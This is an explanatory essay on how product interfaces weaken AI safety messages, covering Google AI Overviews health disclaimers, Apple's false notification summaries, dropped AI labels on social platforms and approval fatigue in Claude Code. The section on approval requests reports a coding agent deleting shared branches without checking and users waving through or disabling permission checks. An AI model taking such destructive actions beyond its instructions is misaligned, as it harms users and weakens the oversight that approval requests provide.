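# How interface design can undo the safety behavior of AI models

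## From model output to what the user sees

People who use an AI assistant almost always reach the AI model through a product that a company has built around it. The model is a program that has learned to write replies by training on very large amounts of text. Its developers train it further to take precautions such as attaching warnings to medical information, admitting doubt, sending people to a doctor or a lawyer, and asking before deleting files. A model-level safety behavior is a protective act that training makes a model likely to perform. The product layer is everything the company builds between the model and the user, including the instructions to the model, the software that processes its output, the screen design and the default settings. The interface is the part of that layer that the user sees and operates.

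Many of these protective acts consist of words, so they protect only users who see them. A company can train a model to write a good warning and then put it behind a button that few people press.

### One medical answer, from model to screen

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a medical example in which a user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. The approved answer is about 110 words long. It says that dizziness has many possible causes, names the typical one (orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing), lists what can bring that on, and suggests getting up slowly. After about 80 words, it adds the caveat that anyone with sudden, frequent or severe dizziness, or with a medical condition that could explain it, should consult a doctor.

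Before the model writes a response, it receives instructions, which OpenAI ranks by authority. The "root" rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers (the companies that build apps on the model) and then from users. The rule that calls for a short disclaimer or a referral on medical, legal and financial questions is a developer-level default, which developers may explicitly override. A developer can therefore put "two sentences, no disclaimers" in its instructions, and the model may never write one.

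Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its Claude models. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document that guides Claude's training, explain that "operators", the businesses building on Claude, can adjust or restrict its default behaviors within Anthropic's policies. One of their examples is an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics even if a user asks. Claude should simply follow it, they write, since a business could plausibly have a good reason and the potential for harm is low. The user may have no way to see that such an instruction exists. (Anthropic's web page folds the section that explains all this. Folding means hiding content until the reader clicks or taps to expand it.)

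The model then generates its answer from start to finish. If the developer has capped the length, an answer that runs too long is cut off at the end, which is where the caveat is in the dizziness example. Some models also write out private reasoning before they answer. OpenAI shows users at most a summary of this reasoning, so a doubt that appears there but not in the answer may never reach anyone.

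The product's software receives the finished text and can pass it on whole, filter it, pull out one field, or have another model summarize it. An app that previews the first 60 words of the dizziness answer will show the likely cause without the referral. A one-line summary might read "This is usually orthostatic hypotension", which is very close to the bare diagnosis that OpenAI prints beside the approved answer as an example of a violation. The user would then see something like the bad answer even though the model's output was fine. The model cannot correct for this in advance in apps that use OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software call the model, because it cannot know how its messages relate to what an end user sees, or even whether there is an end user.

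The interface then displays the remaining text. Designers decide whether the caveat appears at the top or the bottom, what size and color it is, and whether users have to tap to see it. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, put some of their text behind a "show more" button. Finally, the user has to notice the caveat and act on it.

### Which behaviors need a display

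The main model-level safety behaviors that depend on display are these:

- Caveats, which limit an answer ("this applies to healthy adults"). They are easy to separate from the claim they limit, because the claim reads perfectly well alone.
- Expressed doubt. OpenAI counts it among the ways to reduce harm from a model's mistakes, such as a wrong medication dosage. A product that extracts only the dosage from the reply loses the doubt.
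- Referral to professionals.
- Crisis messages, such as a suicide hotline number. In OpenAI's example the number comes after several sentences of sympathy, and a reply that opens with "I am not a therapist" and goes straight to the hotline is listed as a violation. There is a real tension here, since the order that makes for a humane conversation also puts the number where a preview would cut it off.
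- Disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, which a product can weaken with a human name and photograph.
- Requests for approval, when a model acts as an agent and wants to send an email or delete files. The product must show the request, and it must also hold the action until the user answers. Product settings can remove the question altogether. In one of OpenAI's examples the user has switched on an "auto-apply code" option, and the correct behavior is to change the code without asking. OpenAI also warns against asking too often, because users could get into the habit of approving everything.

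Refusals depend less on the interface than caveats do. When a model declines to explain how to build a weapon, it protects people by leaving out the instructions, and changing the font size or folding a panel can't restore them. A product can still defeat a refusal in other ways, such as by sending the request to a more permissive model, and the interface still has to display the reason for the refusal or any alternative the model offers. Someone who reads only a model's raw output can therefore learn a lot about how its refusals will work in practice, but much less about how its caveats will.

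### Model-written caveats and fixed disclaimers

A safety message is any text or label meant to make the user more careful, whoever wrote it. A model-written caveat is one the model composes as part of its answer, such as the advice to see a doctor about severe dizziness. A fixed disclaimer, such as a line under the chat box saying that the AI can make mistakes, is added by the product in the same form to every answer, or to every answer on a topic. OpenAI makes this distinction too. Next to its rule on medical and legal questions, it notes that ChatGPT has a general disclaimer, "independent of model responses", that asks users to check important facts.

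Critics of AI products often confuse fixed disclaimers with caveats written by the model. Shrinking or removing a fixed disclaimer may leave users worse off and put the company in legal trouble, but it doesn't undo any of the model's training, because the model never produced the disclaimer. When an interface hides a model-written caveat, users don't see the result of a behavior that the company or its supplier trained for and can measure in tests. Some cases fall in between. For example, a developer may instruct a model to end each answer with a set sentence, so the model writes the words but the developer chooses them.

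A fixed disclaimer also contains nothing about dizziness, whereas the model's caveat tells this user which symptoms should worry them. Such caveats are most useful when they don't appear everywhere. Askell and Carlsmith give another reason to use them selectively. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that doesn't serve the person, might generalize toward protecting itself instead of helping. If developers make caveats rarer and better targeted, users lose more each time the interface hides one.

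### Dark patterns, by intent or by effect

Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for interfaces "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things". The term now covers designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Some writers, including Brignull, prefer the term "deceptive patterns".

In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018), Gray, Kou and colleagues collected 118 examples of dark patterns from social media, designers' blogs, news outlets and their own use of products, and sorted them into five strategies. Nagging interrupts the user repeatedly. Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be. Sneaking hides, disguises or delays relevant information. Interface interference gives some actions an unfair visual advantage over others. Forced action makes the user do one thing before doing another.

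Among the dark patterns that Gray and colleagues describe, the closest fit for safety messages is hidden information, a subtype of interface interference in which relevant content sits in fine print, discolored text or terms and conditions. Their example is a bank's registration page with a small checkbox, inside a long list of small text, for opting out of the sale of the customer's data. Preselection, another subtype, covers default settings, so it would include an agent that ships with approval requests turned off, if that default goes against the user's interests. Gray and colleagues also noticed that some dark patterns do well in usability tests. A short, clean AI answer without its caveat may well please testers too.

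Brignull's definition requires someone who means to trick the user, but much of the later work drops that requirement. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merges ten lists of dark patterns from researchers, a practitioner and regulators. It classifies nagging as a kind of forced action and adds a strategy called social engineering, which includes false urgency. It also describes as increasingly dominant the view that a dark pattern impairs people's ability to make autonomous and informed choices "regardless of the designer's intent". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024) states that "Dark patterns are about effect, not intent." The state's regulation, however, makes intent a factor to consider, though not a decisive one, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA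 Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*.

One reason for the shift is that outsiders can examine an interface but can't observe what its designer intended. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, set intent aside for this reason and because they were concerned with outcomes. AI adds another reason. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied manipulation in the wording of chatbot replies rather than the layout around them, and pointed out that such wording can emerge from training without anyone planning it.

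A designer's intent matters little to whether a warning reaches the user. One designer may fold a medical caveat to save space on a phone and another to make the answer look more confident, but the user sees the same screen. Judging a design by its effect does require someone to measure that effect. Intent matters more to whether a design should be called a "dark pattern", because the term is an accusation and seems harsh for a team that made an honest mistake. Baroni, Puska and Pereira (2026), in *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon*, hold that intent separates a deceptive pattern from an anti-pattern, their term for design that is bad through ignorance or inexperience. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a paper on how dark patterns manipulate AI agents that browse the web, also treats the intent to deceive or manipulate as central.

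### A chain of four probabilities

A safety message works only if four things happen in turn. The model (or the product) has to write it, the interface has to show it, the user has to notice it, and the user has to act on it. In symbols:

P(works) = P(written) × P(shown, if written) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(acted on, if noticed)

Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the multiplication holds without any assumption that the steps are independent.

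Suppose, hypothetically, that a model includes a caveat in 90% of the answers that need one, the interface always shows it, half of the users shown it notice it, and 40% of those act on it. The share of users who need the caveat and act on it is then 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18%. If the product team collapses the end of each answer, where the caveat appears, and only 30% of users expand it, that share falls to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 5.4%, although a test of the model alone would still give 90%.

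The example assumes that people who expand the answer are no more attentive than those who don't. They are probably more attentive, which would reduce the loss. But to eliminate it, two thirds of the people who are shown the caveat would have to notice it and act on it, compared with one fifth before.

Noticing a warning and acting on it should be separate factors because people can do the first without the second. Shi and colleagues showed 34 participants pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Most participants who recognized a manipulation resisted it, but some accepted or even preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. The study was small and looked at manipulation, so it gives no figure for warnings.

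The first factor may also be far below 0.9. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that disclaimers in language models' answers to medical questions fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. If the first factor is 0.97% and the other illustrative numbers stay the same, the chain gives about 0.2% without folding and 0.06% with it. At that level the interface makes little difference, because the model rarely produces a disclaimer that it could hide. These figures cover only disclaimers, however, and models may refer people to doctors more often than that.

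### What would prove that an interface undoes a behavior

An experiment could test whether the interface undoes the model's safety behavior by keeping the output identical, changing only the display, and measuring whether users behave differently. Researchers would randomly assign people to see the dizziness answer with its caveat either in plain view or folded away, then record what they do, such as whether they book an appointment or look for a second source. A third group would see the answer without the caveat, for comparison. The interface has undone the safety behavior completely if people with the folded caveat behave just like those with no caveat, and partly if their behavior falls between that of the other two groups.

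Much of the evidence that sounds relevant doesn't meet this standard. A screenshot of a buried caveat is evidence of what was shown, and a survey of trust measures what people say, but neither establishes what users did. Two companies' chatbots usually differ in model as well as interface, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the interface. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer. Statements presenting an AI system's motives as good, evil or neutral changed how people interacted with it, while the model stayed the same. However, the experiment varied an introduction to the system, not the display of a warning.

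## Audits of health warnings in AI search and chatbots

An audit of an AI product records what its model writes, or what its screens display, in reply to a set of questions. It can measure the first two of the four probabilities in the chain (that a warning is written and that it is shown), but not whether users notice the warning, act on it or come to harm.

Health questions are worth auditing because a missing warning could matter and many people now get AI answers to them. In a July 2025 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% of people who used search engines to ask about a symptom or condition had seen AI-generated responses at the top of the results, according to EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*.

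### Google's disclaimer behind "Show more"

In February 2026 the Guardian investigated how Google displays warnings on medical answers in AI Overviews. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* found no disclaimer where Google first presents medical advice. According to the version of the article in the Irish Examiner, users first see a short summary with a "Show more" button. Pressing it reveals more AI-written medical advice and, below all of it, a disclaimer in a smaller, lighter font. The disclaimer includes the sentence "For medical advice or a diagnosis, consult a professional" and ends with a line about possible mistakes.

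Folding, placement and typography all made the disclaimer easier to miss. The article doesn't give the number of searches, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happened. But Google did not deny that the disclaimer was missing from the first view, or that it came last and in a smaller, lighter font, so the description is fairly reliable for February 2026.

A Google spokesperson called it inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews don't encourage people to seek professional advice. The spokesperson said that, besides the disclaimer, the summaries themselves "frequently mention seeking medical attention" when appropriate.

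The Guardian had described a fixed disclaimer, whereas Google was pointing to caveats written by the model, so both could be right. If the model reliably put good caveats near the top of its summaries, the buried disclaimer would matter less. But a caveat near the end of a long answer would be hidden behind the same "Show more" button as the disclaimer. Google's defense depends on how often the summaries contain caveats and how many of those appear before the button. The spokesperson's statement included no figures on either.

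Sonali Sharma, a Stanford researcher who also led the study of declining disclaimers in language models, told Gregory that a summary that feels complete reassures people and so discourages them from clicking "Show more". Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT said that disclaimers disrupt automatic trust. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the disclaimer at the very top, in the same font size as everything else. These views are plausible, but testing them requires experiments on disclaimers.

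A month earlier the Guardian had found that AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without mentioning that age, sex and ethnicity affect them, as Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) recounts. Moving the standard disclaimer to the top would have sent some readers to a doctor, but it wouldn't have told anyone that the range might not apply to them. Google responded by no longer showing AI Overviews for particular searches. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* names two of these searches, both for the normal range of liver tests. Google left AI Overviews in place for many other medical searches.

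### How often AI Overviews advise seeing a doctor

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the best available check on Google's reply. For questions about pregnancy and baby care, it compares AI Overviews with featured snippets, an older Google feature that displays a passage copied from a web page.

They began with 10.4 million real Bing queries and narrowed these down to well-formed questions on the two topics. They sampled 1,037 of them across six types, such as "how to" and "when" questions. They also wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of 157 yes-or-no questions, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" This made 1,508 queries. On April 8 and 9, 2025, software ran each one on Google from a New York address without logging in, and saved the page.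 AI Overviews appeared for 1,272 of the queries and featured snippets for 490.

People then read the answers and coded each one for "safeguard cues", meaning any suggestion to consult a health professional. A cue was explicit if the answer described the consultation as necessary or important ("it's crucial to consult") and implicit if it described it as optional ("if needed"). This definition excludes other safety advice, so an answer telling pregnant women to avoid Alka-Seltzer because it contains aspirin would count as having no safeguard unless it also suggested consulting a health professional. Two coders agreed closely on a trial sample of 30 answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance).

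About 11% of the 1,272 AI Overviews (roughly 135) contained a cue, compared with 7% of featured snippets. Explicit cues appeared in 9% of AI Overviews and implicit cues in 2%.

Many of the questions hardly call for a doctor, such as how long baby acne lasts, so the 11% figure does not mean that the other 89% of answers failed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established standard for which queries should get a safeguard. The breakdown by question type also gives some support to Google's claim that the advice appears "when appropriate." Explicit advice to see a professional appeared in 13% to 21% of AI Overviews for the three versions of the yes-or-no questions, many of which asked directly whether something was safe, but in no more than 9% for any of the six types in the main sample. The model therefore seems to add the advice more often where it is more relevant. Even so, about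 four in five answers to the yes-or-no questions lacked it, so I would not use Google's word "frequently."

The data are also ten months older than Google's statement, so the summaries may have improved in between.

The AI-written summaries did slightly better than featured snippets, which are short extracts and can easily leave out a warning that appears elsewhere on the source page.

Hu and colleagues don't say whether the 11% counts cues in folded text. Their software extracted answers from the saved code of each page, which may or may not contain the text behind a "Show more" button before anyone clicks it. If the software captured the folded text, the share of first views with a cue may have been below 11%. If it didn't, the 11% describes the first view, and the share of full answers with a cue may have been higher.

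The paper also doesn't mention Google's fixed disclaimer. The disclaimer's advice to consult a professional seems to meet the paper's definition, so if the coders had seen it under most answers, the rate should have been far higher than 11%. Perhaps the software didn't collect it, the coders left it out, or Google wasn't showing it on these searches in April 2025. The paper links to the code and data, so another researcher could probably settle at least part of this.

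Hu and colleagues measured one effect of typography by comparing a "quick scanner", who reads only the words Google highlights in most of its answers, with a "thorough reader", who reads everything. On the 322 pages that had both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, the two full answers were inconsistent with each other 32.3% of the time, and the highlighted parts 40.7% of the time. One answer about eating brie during pregnancy included a warning to avoid all mould-ripened soft cheeses with a white coating. The highlighting began after "should avoid", so a quick scanner would have seen a list of cheeses without the warning.

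The product layer protected users in other cases. The researchers found 157 AI Overviews in the page code that Google didn't show. About 16% of these had low relevance to the query, compared with 1% of the visible ones, and they often included anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. Testing only the model's raw output would have made Google's product look worse than it was.

### Changes to AI Overviews through 2026

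Google has kept changing how AI Overviews look, and some of the changes affect how much of the answer is hidden at first. In late August 2026, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses* that some searches now loaded the full answer without a "Show more" button and opened a box for follow-up questions in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. For *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, Kerns (2026) tried a range of searches and got expanded answers on desktop for every search for a definition, but the same searches still gave shortened answers on a phone.

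Google's Robby Stein said that the answers expand only on topics where the company's systems rate this as most useful, and that the expansion stops if the user has already started scrolling. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default* that by November 11, Google was expanding the answers to all definition searches.

If answers expanded automatically, users would no longer have to click to reach the health disclaimer, but it might still be out of view. Many of the expanded answers that Kerns saw filled the browser window, so a disclaimer at the end would be off the screen until the user scrolled down. An auditor working from the page's code would count the disclaimer as displayed even if the user left after the first few lines and never saw it.

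Schwartz reported in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (2026) that the "AI Overview" label went missing from some desktop results in October. The examples were about films and television shows, not health, and the same results still had the label on a phone. Schwartz suspected a bug, because one had caused missing AI labels at Google before. Testing the model would not have caught the problem, because the product, not the model, adds the label.

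Google also experimented with the links that let users check an answer. In late October it was reportedly testing the removal of the card that lists sources on desktop (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Dropping Citations Cards From AI Overviews*). Two weeks later it tested moving the source icons from the top of the answer to the bottom, which Schwartz (2026), in *Google Placing Citation/Source Icons At Bottom Of AI Overviews*, thought would make sources even harder to find. These tests seem at odds with Google's own advice. Its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, tells users to check important information in more than one place and to click the supporting links. The page also states that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes", a stronger warning than the disclaimer under the answer, which says that responses "may include mistakes".

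At least one experiment made a warning more prominent. In November 2025 Google tested a much larger notice at the bottom of AI Overviews, with the words "Double-check important information", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025). The notice did not replace a health-specific warning, and users still had to reach the bottom to see it.

None of these reports describes where the health disclaimer now appears. Reporters documented expanded answers involving definitions, which doesn't establish that Google also expands answers about symptoms or treatments. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, an audit from May 2026, doesn't resolve this either, because its four research questions concern when the summaries appear, the quality of their sources, their fidelity to those sources and their effect on publishers. The Guardian's description may still be accurate, but it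 dates from February, and Google has changed the surrounding design several times since.

### Whether the models themselves warn less

Users might also see fewer warnings because models write fewer of them. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou tested this in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, which reported the fall in warnings from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. They asked each language model 500 medical questions, three times each. The questions came from common patient searches, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results.

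The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers' reported trend, a drop of 8.1 percentage points a year, matches a straight line through four yearly averages. One model can also change a yearly average substantially. The 2024 average was 7.5%, and if all nine models counted equally, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 57.2%, accounts for more than 6 of those points.

The decline doesn't depend on the 2022 model, however. The average was 12.4% in 2023, when the study covered three models, and disclaimers became rarer within each of the four companies that had a model in the 2025 group:

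| Company | Earlier models | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (2023): 16.5%; GPT-4 Turbo (2023): 14.7% | GPT-4.5: 0% |
| xAI | Grok Beta (2023): 6% | Grok 3: 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024): 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (2024): 7.3%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024): 2.5% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1.8% |

The study's figures for medical images are less convincing. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of readings of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But they also report 2025 rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash of 26.9%, 68.8% and 26.0% on the three kinds of image. A simple average over the four 2025 models is about 10%, so the decline looks real but much smaller than reported.

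The definition of a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues counted statements that the model is not a medical professional, such as "I am an AI", and excluded suggestions to consult a doctor, which Hu and colleagues counted. OpenAI's approved answer to the dizziness question, which advises some people to see a doctor, would therefore count as a safeguard in Hu's study but not as a disclaimer in Sharma's. If a model stopped writing "I am not a doctor" and began listing the symptoms that need urgent care, its disclaimer rate in Sharma's data would fall to zero, though its users might be better off. Some of the decline may be deliberate, since OpenAI treats opening a sensitive conversation with "I am not a therapist" as a violation.

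Across the image models, higher diagnostic accuracy went with fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), so models may warn less because they make fewer mistakes. Sharma and colleagues still regard this as a safety concern, since even an accurate model is no substitute for a professional and its confident answers may lead users to overestimate it. The pattern across the medical questions is also hard to explain by accuracy or danger alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo put disclaimers on 80.7% of its mental health answers but on only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

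The researchers tested all the models through their APIs, without the products built around them. They therefore couldn't see fixed disclaimers in chat apps or the effect of a company's instructions to the model, and they recommend that future work compare APIs with web interfaces. They ran the tests between February and April 2025, so the results don't cover the models people use in late 2026.

The decline in model-written disclaimers can't explain what the Guardian found, because Google's product adds its disclaimer regardless of what the model writes. The decline could explain part of what users see in other products, where a company that wants to show a warning must either change the model's training or add a fixed disclaimer to the screen.

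### Disclaimers on chatbot screens

Fixed disclaimers on chatbots may have become less prominent too. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (Kereopa-Yorke, 2025) compared the earliest public interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok with those in use in March 2025. In 2022, ChatGPT's screen had a column headed "Limitations" that covered errors, bias and gaps in its knowledge. By 2025, Grok had one small line below the input box: "Grok can make mistakes. Verify its outputs." Across all five products, disclaimers appeared in smaller, fainter text and less central positions than statements about what the chatbot could do.

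Kereopa-Yorke attributes this to commercial pressure to build trust, even if expectations become less realistic. That may be right, but the evidence consists of screenshots, which don't show why a company redesigned a page. The main illustration of the change also compares early ChatGPT with a later Grok, a different company's product, so it doesn't establish that either company shrank its own disclaimer. Three researchers coded the screens independently and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82), but the paper reports no font sizes, contrast ratios or distances from the answer, so it is hard for others to check whether disclaimers became "smaller" and "fainter".

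Those measurements would be easy to collect from saved screens of the same product at different dates. They would also be useful outside research, now that authorities in Italy have brought cases over how chatbots display their warnings. A shorter disclaimer isn't necessarily worse, since a single line that stays next to the input box might reach more people than a detailed column on an opening screen. The paper includes no test of which one users notice.

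## Incident and court records on AI labels, approval requests and crisis messages

Audits only examine what appears on the screen. News reports of incidents, companies' usage figures and lawsuits cover some of what happened afterwards, such as a broadcaster complaining, a programmer clicking "approve" or a family going to court. These records therefore come closer than audits to showing whether users noticed a safety message and whether they acted on it.

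Incident and court records are a skewed sample. An incident usually becomes public because somebody noticed it and had a reason to go to a newspaper or a lawyer. Outsiders rarely know how many similar cases went unnoticed, or how often the product worked as intended, so they can't calculate a failure rate. A single case also can't prove that the interface caused the outcome, because it doesn't show what the person would have done with a different screen. In a lawsuit, the complaint contains one side's allegations, and the defendant's answer is just as partisan. A well-documented case can still establish how a failure happened, but not how common it is.

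### A false headline under the BBC's name

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in the UK in December 2024. One feature condenses several notifications from the same app into a short summary. Within days, the BBC complained to Apple about one of these summaries. It had made BBC News appear to report that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the healthcare executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself, though the BBC had published no such story.

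9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* reproduces the whole summary, which joined three unrelated stories with semicolons, the false one first, followed by items on Syria and South Korea. The summary appeared on top of the stack of BBC notifications, and users had to tap it to see the original headlines. *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* (Willison, 2024) mentions a similar error with a New York Times headline. After the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu's arrest, the summary read "Netanyahu arrested".

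The model caused the error by writing a false sentence, but the interface made it worse by showing that sentence under the BBC's name, where the BBC's own headlines normally appear, and by hiding the accurate text that would have exposed the mistake. Readers would have been much more likely to catch it if the false sentence had appeared beside the real headline, with "summary by Apple" above it.

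The safety message that failed here was a tiny, fixed icon that marked the text as a summary. iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* said the icon was easy to miss and that many iPhone owners probably didn't know what it meant. As far as anyone knows, the interface didn't remove a caveat written by the model. The model expressed no doubt, and one line covering three news stories has little room for any.

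In January 2025 Apple suspended AI notification summaries for news and entertainment apps in test versions of its software, according to Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*. For other apps, it italicized the summaries and let users turn them off app by app from the lock screen. It also began telling users, when they first enable the feature, that summaries are in beta and may produce unexpected results. Apple said news summaries would return in a later update.

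Only the suspension dealt with the false headlines directly. The notice appears once, so a person who reads a wrong summary months later has to remember it. The italics are visible when the person reads the summary, but they help only readers who know that italics mean a machine wrote the text. iDownloadBlog expected some people to wonder why the typeface had changed in some of their notifications. Neither outlet mentions any test of whether users understood the change.

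Both errors concerned major international news stories, which many people could check at once. A wrong summary of a local news item, or of a message from a relative, would probably have attracted no attention. The incident therefore shows how a summary can gain credibility from a publisher's name, but not how often Apple's summaries were wrong or how many people believed them.

### Labels that platforms drop from AI images and videos

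Content Credentials is a technical standard for attaching data to an image or video about where it came from, including which AI system generated it. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing it in 2021. The company that runs the AI generator attaches the data, and a social media platform is then supposed to read it and show viewers a label. This safety message reaches viewers only if both companies' products preserve it, and the company that attached it has no control over the platform.

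For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app. They confirmed that the file contained data identifying it as AI-generated, including the phrase "Created using Generative AI", and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the data. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, and they had to click through to the video's description to see it. The notice described the clip as "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

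This was a small test, with one clip and one attempt per platform, but it was better designed than most incident reports. The generator's output was identical every time, so the generator can't have caused the missing labels. Seven platforms showed no warning at all. YouTube put its warning in the collapsed description, so viewers who never opened the description would have seen no warning there either.

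Google, which owns YouTube, responded that Content Credentials is one part of its approach and that adoption will take time. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which together own several of the largest platforms, sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard.

OpenAI's Sora put a visible watermark on its clips, but The Washington Post reported that the version for software developers added neither the watermark nor the embedded data, and that customers on the "pro" plan could download some videos without the watermark.

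Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that October. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. When Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 new files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, every platform except Instagram had improved:

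| Platform | Share of AI posts labeled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Some of the remaining failures started with the generator. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from its own meta.ai, so other platforms had no credentials to read. Labeling could be much better when the generator did attach them. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to the news standards body IPTC's account of the audit. Labeling also depended on the device used for the upload, so a file posted from a phone may reach viewers without the warning it would have had if posted from a laptop.

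According to *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026), a guide for marketers, YouTube has since made its AI labels more prominent and begun to label some realistic AI videos whose makers didn't disclose the use of AI. If so, the buried notice from October 2025 may no longer be typical.

These audits do give rates, because the testers knew how many files they had posted, but the rates apply only to those files, which came straight from well-known tools. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* started instead from misleading posts already in circulation. Of those with AI-generated images or video, only 16.5% had a visible label, and together they had collected about 34 million views. One likely reason for the lower figure is that people who want to deceive choose tools that add no data, or remove it before posting, and an improved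 display would do little about that.

### Approval requests that users wave through

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code on the user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as "purposefully conservative".

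Unlike questions a model decides to ask, these approval requests come from software outside the model. The software triggers them whenever the model attempts certain kinds of action, whether or not the model detects any danger. They therefore resemble a fixed disclaimer, except that the software also holds the action until the user answers.

Software issues approval requests partly because models don't always ask when they should. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a code project). The agent listed the branches, including those on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The model was at fault for deleting without checking. The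 published account doesn't include the permission settings in force, so we can't tell from it whether an approval request would have prevented the damage.

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of approval requests, and a few months later its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The high rate alone doesn't prove that, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

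Anthropic's better evidence is a comparison with plans. When Claude asks users to approve a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time, so they evidently don't approve everything they're shown. The comparison is still imperfect, since people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently rather than because they see a risk.

Users can also switch the requests off. Anthropic's figures from mid-2026 suggest that a large share had done so, at least in part:

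- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- 62% had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips all permission checks.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

A user who chooses "don't ask again" can permit far more than they have in mind. Suppose that Claude asks to run a short Python script to count the lines in a file, and the user, tired of such questions, allows all Python commands from then on. A Python script can also delete a folder or send files to a stranger, so this rule permits almost anything the agent might do. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command outright and another 43% have broad rules of this kind, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice". Its wording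 leaves some doubt about whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Someone who tested the product with its original settings would find that it asked before every risky command, although for many users it no longer did.

Anthropic tested whether people would catch a dangerous request by having a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits other research on habituation to repeated warnings.

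These people were working in a test environment with no code or customers of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be in their own work. They also couldn't turn the requests off permanently. Still, the result is unusually direct evidence about a safety message that users plainly saw. In terms of the chain, the interface showed the request every time, and users both noticed it and acted on it about one time in seven.

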